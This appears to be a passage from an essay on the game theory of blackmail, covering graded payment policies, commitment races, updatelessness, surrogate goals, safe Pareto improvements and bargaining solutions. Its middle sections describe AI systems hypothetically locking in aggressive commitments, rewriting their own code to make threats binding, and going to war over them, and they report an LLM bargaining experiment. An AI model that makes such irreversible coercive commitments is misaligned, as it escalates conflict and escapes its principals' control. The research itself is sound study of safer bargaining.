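*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change of heart in a laboratory experiment. One household already holds ten red lottery tickets, and the subject decides who gets ten blue ones. Most people give all the blue tickets to the other household, so that both have an even chance. But if they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally, which raises the first household's overall chance to 75%. About 40% of subjects strictly preferred to bind themselves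 in advance, while about 30% preferred to stay flexible. Those most prone to switch were more likely to want flexibility. These subjects had nothing of their own at stake, so a blackmail victim has a much stronger reason to want another try.

Schelling saw the same difficulty in threats that leave something to chance. Such threats work only if the chance comes from outside the threatener's control. A government can't simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

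Cryptography can prevent the victim from controlling the roll. A hash like the one the employee offered in *Probabilistic Negotiation* isn't enough, because she could have picked a number that would make her pay. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes a standard solution called "coin flipping over telephone". Two people each privately pick a 0 or a 1 and publish a sealed version of it. They then reveal their choices, and the result depends on whether the two match. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

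Once a threat has arrived, both the victim and the blackmailer prefer payment to a refusal that may lead him to carry out the threat, so they could rig the toss by agreeing on choices that produce a payment. The second number therefore has to come from a source neither controls, such as the next national lottery draw. If the victim must publish proof of the draw with every payment, a single payment without valid proof shows that she cheated. A graded policy is then as easy to check as categorical refusal, as long as the payments are discovered.

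*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) offers a more elaborate tool, a way to prove that a coin with a hidden probability was tossed honestly while revealing only how it landed. But the odds deter a blackmailer only if he knows them, so a victim has little reason to hide them. *Picking vs. Guessing Secrets* (2015), which analyses how people should choose passwords, similarly concludes that when attackers lose something with each guess, the randomization must be public knowledge and verifiable to be credible. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) still lists as an open problem how players could check that an opponent kept to the agreed odds, and suggests cryptography as a good candidate for solving it.

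A third party could also make the draw. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) models players who publicly commit to a lottery over payments, and the result is then verified and enforced. A victim might leave the money and the decision with a lawyer, who would find it easier to follow an unlucky draw than the victim would. The arrangement fails if the victim can overrule the lawyer or borrow the money elsewhere.

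### The argument from simplicity

Schelling advises anyone making a threat to leave as little discretion as possible in carrying it out. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had adjusted them, and the announcement wasn't very believable. A victim who says she is "less likely" to pay large demands has the same problem unless she publishes the exact odds.

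Schelling also points out that the two sides in the Second World War never formally negotiated over poison gas, yet neither used it. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" was easy to understand. "Never pay" has the same advantage. The victim doesn't have to decide whether two letters make one demand, whether a lower price deserves a new answer, or how much the blackmailer spent. The blackmailer doesn't have to follow her calculations either, so he is less likely to misunderstand them and threaten her as a result.

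The comparison with gas isn't exact, since Schelling was writing about enemies who could barely communicate, and a company can publish a formula. Some simple rules also allow some payment. For example, the victim could promise to pay no more than 2 in total for any one secret. She wouldn't need a die to follow that rule, and a single larger payment would show that she had broken it. But it would save her very little, since few blackmailers would settle for 2.

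A victim who refuses all blackmail is still tempted to pay every time she is threatened, while one who pays with a set probability is tempted only when the random draw requires her to refuse. Either can cheat by paying in secret, though the blackmailer who collects will know. The refuser has more to lose if others find out, because her first known payment disproves her claim that she never pays, whereas a victim with a graded policy can always say that the draw required her to pay.

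## Whether blackmailers respond to the victim's policy

Categorical refusal and the graded policy deter only blackmailers who respond to the victim's policy. Others will threaten her anyway. They may send the same letter to everybody, misjudge her badly, or have decided to ignore her policy so that it can't influence them.

### How many blackmailers have to respond

Suppose a share u of potential blackmailers demand 30 regardless of the victim's policy, and the rest demand whatever earns them most. As before, each refusal costs her 50 on average.

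If she refuses every demand, the responsive blackmailers leave her alone and each unresponsive one causes her a loss of 50, so her average loss per potential blackmailer is 50u. If she pays any demand below 50, she pays 30 to each unresponsive blackmailer and just under 50 to each responsive one, so her average loss is about 50 − 20u. Under the graded policy, she pays a demand for 30 just under 30% of the time. The responsive blackmailers again leave her alone, and each unresponsive one causes her an average loss of about 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 44, so her average loss per potential blackmailer is about 44u.

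| Share who always demand 30 | Refuse everything | Graded policy | Pay anything below 50 | Pay up to 30 and no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.4 | 48 | 30 |
| 50% | 25 | 22 | 40 | 30 |
| 70% | 35 | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| 80% | 40 | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| 100% | 50 | 44 | 30 | 30 |

The threshold rule beats both refusal and the graded policy only if more than about 78% of blackmailers ignore the victim's policy. That figure changes with the size of the fixed demand, but it never falls below about 73%.

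The last column shows that she can improve on the threshold rule if she knows the usual price. If she pays at most 30, responsive blackmailers also ask for 30, so she loses 30 to every blackmailer. This beats the graded policy once u passes 68%. So even a victim who faces mostly unresponsive blackmailers has a reason to pay less than her full threshold.

When most blackmailers do respond, refusal and the graded policy give nearly the same result. At u = 10%, the graded policy saves the victim only 0.6, and she has to estimate the blackmailer's costs correctly to get it. If she puts his threat cost at 7 instead of 2, as in the earlier example, her policy no longer deters the responsive blackmailers. If they too ask for 30, her average loss rises from 4.4 to about 42. A victim who expects few unresponsive blackmailers and isn't sure of her estimates should probably refuse.

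An agent who refuses all blackmail may wrongly conclude that her policy doesn't work, because she hears only from the blackmailers it failed to deter. If u, the share it doesn't deter, is 10%, she hears from ten of every hundred potential blackmailers and doesn't learn that the policy deterred the other ninety.

### A blackmailer can ignore the victim on purpose

The calculation treats u as fixed, but a blackmailer can choose not to respond to the victim's policy. DiGiovanni (2023) makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, against the view that smart agents can solve bargaining by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness.

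That advice works if nearly every capable agent follows it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they all would. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still notice different evidence, model the situation differently or take different shortcuts. So one agent's decision to be fair needn't mean that the other will decide the same way.

The advice also works if the blackmailer looks at the agent's policy and picks the best response to it. But the agent doesn't let her own policy depend on the blackmailer's, because he would exploit her if she did, and he can reason the same way. If he expects many victims to give in to a threat that nothing can alter, he gains by making one without looking at what they have announced. If a victim tells him that she has committed to refuse, so he should stay away, he may reply that he has committed to threaten, so she should pay.

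In the running example, demanding 40 is profitable if more than 24% of victims pay, and refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20% of such threats. Suppose every blackmailer thinks one victim in three will pay, and every victim thinks refusal will deter one blackmailer in three. Then all the blackmailers send threats and all the victims refuse, so on average each victim loses 50 and each blackmailer loses 12. Both sides guessed wrong, though neither guess was unreasonable.

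The two sides' positions differ somewhat, however. A clash is about four times as bad for the victim as for the blackmailer, so he is more able to risk one. On the other hand, he can often look for an easier victim, while she can't choose who blackmails her, and victims can sometimes band together. Which difference matters most varies from case to case.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, which more agents will accept. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed, since an agent with unusual values or beliefs may think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

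### Commitment races

If an unalterable threat beats a flexible response, and an unalterable refusal beats a flexible threat, both sides want to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents who care only about the consequences of their actions both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. The agent who commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

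An agent can lose the race to commit first simply by thinking about her opponent too soon, because she gives in to any commitment she has learned about by the time she chooses, whenever it is made. This gives her a reason to commit before she has thought much. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, they go to war over the difference. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

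One objection is that people seldom make serious threats or fight destructive battles today, so perhaps advanced AI systems won't either. Kokotajlo replies that a program can commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He presents this as a risk but isn't certain it will be a large one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's, but an opponent who knew about that promise would ask for more.

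*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid commitment races by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a slight overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

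Other people expect agents to escape these races by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned anything about her situation. Like a functional agent, she doesn't need to bind herself in advance, so she has no reason to rush. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those an agent makes only because she hasn't thought of a better compromise. But if, to protect their bargaining power, two updateless agents each ignore the other's demand, they are playing Chicken again, each choosing without knowing what the other will do.

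A researcher who had worked on formal versions of updatelessness described the problem in 2024 as a trade-off. In a game of chicken, a driver who swerves whenever she sees the other car going straight will never crash, but anyone who knows this will go straight. A driver who goes straight whatever the other car does can't be pressured into swerving, but she will crash into anyone with the same policy. Which policy is better depends on how likely a driver initially thought the other was to yield. Two updateless drivers with different starting beliefs can each follow the policy that looks best to them and still crash.

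An agent gains nothing by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because what she has learned will influence that decision. Defenders of updatelessness point out that an updateless agent never has to fear information, since she can settle in advance how she will react to it. But she must also settle in advance which facts may change her answer, when she knows very little about her opponent. Greater intelligence may not help much either if the opponent is equally intelligent, just as getting better at the board game Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

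An updateless blackmail victim's policy depends on her starting estimate of u, the share of blackmailers who are unresponsive. If she thinks it is 10%, she will refuse or use the graded policy, and if she thinks it is 90%, she will pay the usual price. Being updateless means she sticks to her policy, but it doesn't help her work out which estimate is right.

### Stones and boulders

The supporter of the graded rule who applied it to Chicken in 2024 said you should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly as you would treat a person making the same threat, even though the stone can't respond to your policy. The supporter argued that people who base their response on the demand, and ignore the inner workings of whatever makes it, will have fewer such stones thrown at them.

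A reader objected that a driver obviously swerves for a boulder rolling towards her car, and would also swerve for an animal too stupid to predict what she will do. But if she gives way to boulders and stands firm against people, people have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Another reader pointed out that organisations already do something similar by sending an employee with no authority to negotiate. A customer service worker whose job is to get rid of complainers without paying them can't respond to a customer's policy, however clearly the customer explains it.

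The supporter replied that the driver's choice should depend on where the boulder came from. If it fell off a mountain, swerving won't cause more boulders to fall, so she should swerve. If someone pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, it is a threat, and she should treat it as one even if they never thought about her in particular. The same applies to a person who has made himself as unresponsive as a boulder because he expects some people to give way.

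This seems to be the right test, but it can be hard to apply. Suppose the victim gets an automated letter demanding 30. The program that sent it can't respond to her policy, but somebody wrote the program and will probably run it again if it makes money. He may not care what any one victim does, but he will care how many pay. In the short run he seems as unresponsive as a boulder, but over several years he may respond to victims as a group. If she can't tell which kind of threat she faces, she has to choose one policy for both, as in the calculation with u.

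### When victims can't separate themselves from the crowd

*Blackmail, continued*, an essay on blackmailing a whole group, uses the example of American prosecutors, who threaten defendants with a long list of charges so that most will plead guilty to a lesser one. When a defendant occasionally refuses, the prosecutor makes an example of him. The threats would stop if every defendant refused, but most don't, so someone who announces that he will never take a deal may only make himself the next example. The essay concludes that even a perfectly rational updateless agent must sometimes give in.

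A reader commenting on the essay imagined ten people who always refuse among a thousand who usually pay. In the running example, if a blackmailer demands 30 from all of them and the thousand pay, he makes 28,000 from the payers and loses only 120 on the refusers. He would still profit if there were 2,300 refusers. For these ten, u is effectively 100%, even if the blackmailer is perfectly rational and would skip them if he knew who they were.

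Refusers could try to make themselves recognisable, which would work if the blackmailer could identify them and nobody else was watching. But if he leaves them unpunished, the payers may decide that anyone who refuses will go unpunished. Another commenter points out that the payers also need to know he can tell the two groups apart. Otherwise he has a reason to punish even people he knows will never pay.

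Suppose the blackmailer has compromising photographs of several people. Publishing one person's photographs costs him 20, but it frightens another person, who was about to refuse, into paying 30. Carrying out the threat now earns him a net 10, so k, the cost of carrying it out, is effectively −10. He would even threaten someone he was certain would refuse, since he would spend 2 on making the threat and 20 on carrying it out, then collect 30 from the other person.

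A victim's refusal can protect her if the blackmailer would leave her alone once he was certain she would refuse. But if he would threaten her anyway as a warning to others, neither refusal nor any acceptance function will deter him. She can still make the threat less useful to him by keeping the others from hearing about it or by persuading them to refuse too.

Victims find it hard to act together. Commenters on *Blackmail, continued* suggested a joint defence fund, or paying whichever member of the group would lose least by refusing. One commenter noted that most American criminal cases end in plea bargains and that the courts could not cope if every defendant insisted on a trial. But each defendant does better by taking the deal, whatever the others do.

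Someone who belongs to a group that usually refuses is in a much better position. A Finnish doctor wrote in the comments that relatives of elderly patients threaten complaints and bad press unless the doctor moves a fairly healthy patient to a nursing home ahead of the queue. The doctor had always refused and had suffered only some bad-mouthing, but found it awkward when a demand matched the right medical decision, because making that decision looked like giving in.

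### Threats that do no harm

If some threats will be made whatever the victim does, she may be able to make them less destructive. In 2017, Baumann proposed giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, something extra to care about so that blackmailers threaten that instead. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent negotiating for him, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as he would about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting her way is the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

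The blackmailer in the running example could instead threaten to burn 20 of his own money, the same amount it would cost him to carry out the original threat. If the victim's agent pays a demand for 30 three times in ten under either threat, his prospects don't change. Her average loss falls from 44 to 9, because she now loses money only when her agent pays. A victim who refuses every demand would lose nothing instead of 50. A threshold payer gains nothing from the change, since she pays before anyone carries out a threat.

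A surrogate goal helps against only some unresponsive blackmailers. Someone who sends the same letter to everybody won't notice the goal and will go on threatening the real harm. It works better against a blackmailer like the one DiGiovanni describes, who studies his victim but deliberately doesn't let her willingness to refuse influence him. He has no reason to threaten to hurt her if threatening to burn money would work just as well.

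He may not have a reason to switch either, because the two threats are equally good for him. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could be slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this would also change how it treats blackmailers who have never heard of surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out. He would prefer the surrogate threat if he had to burn only 19. A victim with a graded policy would then have to lower her chance of paying 30 from 30% to 29%, or the saving would make the threat profitable.

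The arrangement depends on the blackmailer believing that the agent really cares about the surrogate threat. A human victim would find it very hard to pay 30 to stop a stranger from burning his own money. If the blackmailer expects her to dismiss the surrogate threat, he will go back to the real one. She may convince him more easily if she hands the decision to an agent whose instructions or program he can inspect.

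Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI systems built on language models could give in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

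Simply explaining surrogate goals to the model worked worst. Training the model on examples and splitting the job into three separate requests both worked much better, and about equally well. In the three-request method, the model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

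The researchers ran into two difficulties that matter for blackmail more generally. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. An agent that will pay to stop someone from baking pineapple pizzas is very easy to blackmail, because almost anything can serve as a threat. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before they could test surrogate goals.

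### Agreements that leave both sides better off

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't need to agree on who would have won or what would have been fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight instead of two armies, as a historical precedent.

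In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study versions that rely on promises each side can check by watching what the other does. In one version, the players first play a *token game*, in which each only announces a move. They have agreed beforehand what they will actually do after each pair of announcements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add side payments to the idea and apply it to a version of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, to concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. He would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better for him, but it gives the two drivers a larger total to share. Instead of driving at each other, they write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper. They then use the extra option, side payments and, if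 both wrote "dare", a lottery between a real crash and both swerving.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. But neither ever does worse than in the original game, and a clash is much less bad for both. If they had tried to agree to toss a coin over who swerves, each would have expected a payoff of 3, so a driver confident of winning 5 would have refused.

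Without the option to concede, side payments alone can't achieve this, but an outsider can help. The drivers agree never to crash. If both write "dare", they pay the outsider 24, the value a crash would have destroyed, and each still ends up with −9. They sell him the right to this payment in advance. If he thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "dare", the right is worth 2/3 to him, and the drivers share whatever he pays for it.

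In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study *renegotiation*, in which each side keeps its original policy but looks for a less destructive outcome if the two policies clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of that work, says that sufficiently transparent agents can guarantee themselves an outcome at least as good as the worst deal they might have struck. A blackmail victim would then lose no more than she would have by paying.

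Suppose the victim has committed to refusing a demand for 30, and the blackmailer has committed to carrying out his threat. If both keep their commitments, she loses 100 and he loses 22. They could instead agree that she destroys 30 of her own money and he drops the threat. She then loses 30, as if she had paid him, and he loses only the 2 he spent making the threat, as if he had backed down.

But this fallback could make both the victim and the blackmailer bolder. If she can count on it, she never loses more by refusing than by paying, so she may as well refuse every time. He now loses 2 instead of 22 when she refuses, so he can risk making many more threats. Each will want proof that the other isn't bargaining harder because of the agreement. That is hard to prove, because each would have to show what they would have done if the other had rejected the agreement.

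The Center's research agenda describes two further obstacles. An agent willing to sign such agreements may face harsher demands from those who aren't. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and so face a new bargaining problem. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments made improvements possible much more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

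The order in which a victim makes her decisions may matter too. If she arranges for blackmailers to threaten something harmless before she decides how often to pay, she has little reason to pay anyone, and a blackmailer who realises this will prefer to make the real threat. She can avoid this by first giving her agent the surrogate goal, then letting the agent decide how often to pay. The agent cares about the surrogate threats, so it has no reason to refuse them more often than she would have refused real ones.

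## Which demands count as blackmail

An agent that refuses all blackmail needs a yes-or-no test to distinguish blackmail from ordinary trade. A shopkeeper also withholds goods until the customer pays, and an agent that treated this as a threat could not buy food. With such a test, the agent pays nothing when a demand is blackmail and negotiates as usual when it isn't.

The graded policy needs a number. Its formula keeps the blackmailer's expected profit below zero, but a creditor or a shopkeeper has a right to gain something. If g is the gain to which the other party has a right, overreaching earns him less than g as long as

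a(d) < (g + c + qk)/(d + qk).

In the running example, if the victim really owes the threatener 20, the limit for a demand of 30 rises from 30% to 80%. If she sets g too high, he can profit by the amount of her error, just as he can when she overestimates his threat cost.

The threshold payer needs neither the test nor the number. She compares d with qH, and both concern what happens from now on, so she treats a mugger and a tax collector alike. This is an advantage because nobody has yet drawn a line between blackmail and bargaining that satisfies everyone. One contributor to the online forum LessWrong, where people have argued about this for years, suspected that "blackmail" is just our name for whatever we instinctively feel we should refuse. If so, someone advised to refuse blackmail must still rely on instinct to decide which demands to refuse.

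### Baselines

The simplest baseline is what would have happened without the demand. Suppose a lender writes that he will repossess a borrower's car unless she pays her arrears. If he would have taken the car without writing, the letter leaves her no worse off. A union that announces a strike unless its members get a rise leaves the employer worse off, because the members would otherwise have come to work. If a trader asks a starving man for everything he owns in return for bread, and would otherwise have walked past, then by this baseline he has made the man an offer.

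In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick described a problem with using what would have happened anyway as the baseline. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what would have happened anyway, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't be beating him at all. Nozick tentatively suggested that when the two baselines give different results, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

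Under the moral baseline, the lender's demand is not blackmail if the loan was fair, and the trader's demand is blackmail if he has a duty to feed the starving. Whether the strike counts depends on whether the workers owe their labour, and the two sides will probably disagree about that. When firefighters strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people. The moral baseline can also fail to count the standard case of blackmail. If the blackmailer has a right to publish the secret, publishing it takes nothing from the victim that morality guarantees her.

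Under another proposal from LessWrong, a demand is a threat if the other party wouldn't carry out the consequence against a victim he thought couldn't respond to incentives. The lender would still take the car from an unconscious borrower if it was worth more than the cost of fetching it. If the car is scrap, he would leave it, so his letter is a threat, unless he would take the car anyway to frighten his other borrowers. The union wouldn't strike against an employer who couldn't respond, since its members would lose their wages for nothing, so its demand is also a threat by this test.

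This test gives an odd answer for the trader. Charging for the food is extortion if he would have fed a man with no money, but trade if he would have let the man starve. The contributor who proposed the test accepted the same conclusion about a child drowning in a pond. A rescuer who asks you for $1,000 is blackmailing you if he would have jumped in anyway, but selling you a service if he wouldn't have. Another contributor objected that "an agent who can't respond to incentives" isn't well defined, because it leaves open what the agent does instead.

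| Case | What would have happened anyway | What morality requires | If the victim couldn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender will take a valuable car | Not blackmail | Not blackmail if the loan was fair | Not blackmail |
| Workers will strike for higher pay | Blackmail | Depends on whether they owe their labour | Blackmail, unless they would stop work anyway |
| Trader asks a starving man for everything | Not blackmail if he would have walked past | Blackmail if he has a duty to help | Not blackmail if he would have let the man starve |

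An employer who refused all blackmail and used either of the baselines under which strikes count as blackmail would never settle a strike. That seems a bad policy for most employers, which suggests that something is wrong with those baselines.

A simpler idea does better on these cases, which is that you want a blackmailer to pick someone else but want a trader to pick you. Nozick used much the same idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he noted that a blackmailer's victim would be no worse off if the blackmailer didn't exist. The employer wouldn't be better off if the workers didn't exist, so the strike is hard bargaining. The starving man is glad to have met the trader, even at a terrible price, so that isn't blackmail either.

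But this only helps a victim who needs a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't limit what the trader may charge, so it doesn't supply g. It also fails when the same person brings both benefits and threats. For example, an employer may be very glad to have hired an accountant who later threatens to leak the accounts. To judge that demand by itself, we again need a baseline.

### Whether refusing is itself a threat

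In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor noticed that the forum's popular advice to reject unfair splits in the Ultimatum game seems to contradict its popular advice never to give in to threats. Suppose a proposer plans to keep $9 of the $10 and offer the responder $1. The responder says she will reject any offer below $5, which would leave them both with nothing. She would rather have $1 than nothing, so by Schelling's definition this is a threat. A proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore her and offer $1.

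Accepting low offers with reduced probability doesn't remove the difficulty, since each refusal still costs both players money. Even a vow to ignore threats fits the definition, because it commits the victim to refusals that cost her more than paying would, and she makes it to change what blackmailers do.

One reply was that the word has become too broad. If any chance of refusal counts as a threat, the only way to avoid making threats is to accept every offer. Others thought that it depends on fairness, since refusing less than $5 protects a fair share but refusing less than $9 is an attempt to take more. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* had similarly argued that an acceptance rule designed to claim most of the money amounts to stealing the first player's role and making an unfair offer.

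The standard of fairness then has to come from outside the game. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing some apples and Alice proposes an even split. Bob says he is hungrier, so each apple is worth twice as much to him. Alice says he is heavier and should eat less. The payoffs can't settle this, because they don't show how much each person's hunger should count.

Yudkowsky accepts this order of explanation. In the exchange that *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* quotes, he first asks what a fair share would be and then defines a threat relative to it. The essay concerns Muslim voters in Michigan who wanted to punish Kamala Harris in the 2024 election for supporting Israel, though they expected Donald Trump to be worse. Yudkowsky thinks that voting for Trump would be a threat, because it would hurt the voters as well as Harris and they would have no reason to do it if nothing they did could influence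 her. He suggests that they could instead vote for Harris with a probability that depends on what she offers, or prove that they can turn people out by arranging pairs of Harris and Trump votes that cancel out.

A reader asked Yudkowsky why withholding a vote is so different from casting it for the other side. He answered with an example in which the buyer of an artwork would gain $1 million from the sale and values his own life at $1 billion. A seller who refuses to trade with 10% probability costs the buyer $100,000 on average, and so does one who shoots him with 0.01% probability. Yudkowsky says the two still differ. The buyer wants the negotiation to take place because he may gain from it, and he has good reason to be someone people can negotiate with. He would rather the shooting threat had never been made, and no one would have made it to a rock.

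He also admits that the concept is "not theoretically solid". When readers of his novel tried to define a threat exactly, their discussion became the longest thread in the history of the novel's Discord server. He says that he and his colleagues have published no paper devoted to extortion partly because so many problems remain unsolved.

Whether the voters are making a threat depends on what we compare their behaviour with. If they hadn't organised, most of them would presumably have voted for Harris as the lesser evil. Compared with that, even staying at home hurts both sides and looks like a threat. But staying at home is only a refusal to trade if we compare it with a world in which they take no interest in the election.

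Still, the blackmail victim has a fairly good answer to the charge against her. Her vow leaves a blackmailer who stays away exactly where he would have been if she didn't exist, and a proposer whose unfair offer she rejects is in the same position. The blackmailer's threat, however, leaves her worse off than if *he* didn't exist. Schelling's definition covers both the vow and the blackmail because it depends only on whether the speaker would prefer not to follow through.

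### Nash's settlement

The mathematician John Nash had a theory of bargaining that doesn't need to distinguish blackmail from other demands. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) considers two people whose interests are neither completely opposed nor identical, and who can make enforceable agreements. Each chooses a threat. They then tell each other their threats (*Two-Person Cooperative Games with delta-Rationality*, 2025), and each makes a demand. If both demands can be met, the players get what they asked for. If not, they must carry out their threats.

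Both players choose their threats with the settlement in mind. If they can pay each other money, they avoid the threatened outcome and split the savings equally. Suppose the blackmailer in the running example can bind himself to carry out his threat, ignoring what it cost him to make it. Carrying it out would leave him with −20 and the victim with −100, which is 120 worse in total than if nothing happened. Avoiding this saves each of them 60, so he ends up with 40 and she with −40. She therefore pays him 40, which is (H − k)/2.

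The more harm he can do, the more she pays. If he finds a way to cost her 200 while still losing only 20 himself, the payment rises to 90. The victim can lower the payment with a threat of her own. Suppose she can go to the police, at a cost of 10 to herself and 60 to him, and binds herself to do it if they don't agree. If both then carried out their threats, he would lose 80 and she would lose 110, so the payment falls from 40 to 15.

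Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, study an extension of this theory to any number of players. It assigns each player's position a value that includes the player's ability to threaten the others. They point out that the theory also accounts for what "spoilers" lose by doing damage, which is why the blackmailer gets 40 rather than the 50 he would get if he lost nothing by inflicting the harm.

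Nash's result depends on binding threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) consider enforcement a problem in his one-shot setting but a much smaller one when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that a player can do worse in Nash's settlement than in an ordinary equilibrium of the same game. The blackmail victim is an example. If neither side could bind itself, the blackmailer would do nothing and she would keep her 40.

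A victim who refuses all blackmail can accept Nash's arithmetic and still say that it doesn't apply to her, because it gives the amount she would pay if she were willing to settle, which her policy rules out. Diffractor's essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that when victims are willing to settle, dividing gains this way gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting everyone else. Someone who finds an act that means nothing to him but that you would pay $1,000 to avoid can expect $500 for not doing it.

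Diffractor suggests starting the negotiation from what each side would do for its own benefit if talks failed. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* describes similar older schemes, in which the players first play the game without an agreement and then use the outcome as their threats. From Diffractor's starting point, the victim in the running example would pay nothing.

A commenter on the essay defended the nastier threats, arguing that an agent can choose any policy, including carrying out a damaging threat whenever talks fail, and may well choose that policy for what it would gain. The commenter also noted that Diffractor's suggestion gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain.

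### The ROSE value

Suppose the blackmailer comes to enjoy the harm slightly, so that his payoff from carrying it out rises from −20 to 1. He will now carry it out if talks fail, so the negotiation starts from 1 for him and −100 for her. Agreeing makes them better off by 99 in total, which they split equally, so she pays him 50.5. This small change in his tastes raises her payment from zero to more than half the harm.

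Diffractor's next proposal, the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"), was meant to resist threats without jumping like this. It averages the results over every order in which the players could move. In each order, the first mover takes as much of the joint gain as possible and pays the other just enough to match what he could get by pursuing his own interests. When the victim can do nothing except pay, she pays the blackmailer what he would have gained by pursuing his own interests, whoever moves first.

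| What he gains by doing the harm | Payment under Nash's theory | Payment if talks start from what he would really do | Payment under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 65 | 65 | 30 |

Nozick had reached the same price by a different argument. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines an author who, while researching a book, finds a fact about someone that would help sell it. Nozick thinks the author may charge that person for leaving the fact out, but only as much as the author would lose in royalties, even if silence is worth more to the person paying.

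This rule can leave honest sellers with very little. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he will throw away if his customer doesn't take it. Under the ROSE value, she pays him one cent, and a reader of the proposal asked how a baker could live on that. He could call her to agree on a price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she should then be willing to promise $1.01. If she wants bread only half the time and pays only when she does, she should be willing to promise $2.02.

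The answer also depends on which moves the model allows. If the baker and the customer can each hold out for a price, and a sale happens only if they name the same one, the ROSE value returns to an even split. If a loaf is worth 1,000 to a starving man and nothing to the baker, the price could be a cent or 500, depending on which moves are allowed.

The proposal works well against a blackmailer who can simply destroy something, but badly against one who can commit to destroying it *unless* she pays, as Diffractor acknowledges. Suppose the blackmailer in the running example can commit to doing the harm unless he receives just under 100. He gets nearly 100 when he moves first and nothing when she does, so the ROSE value is about 50. That is 10 more than he gets under Nash's theory, which at least deducts half of what the harm would cost him. Since every blackmailer makes a conditional threat,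 the ROSE value doesn't give her a reliable figure for g.

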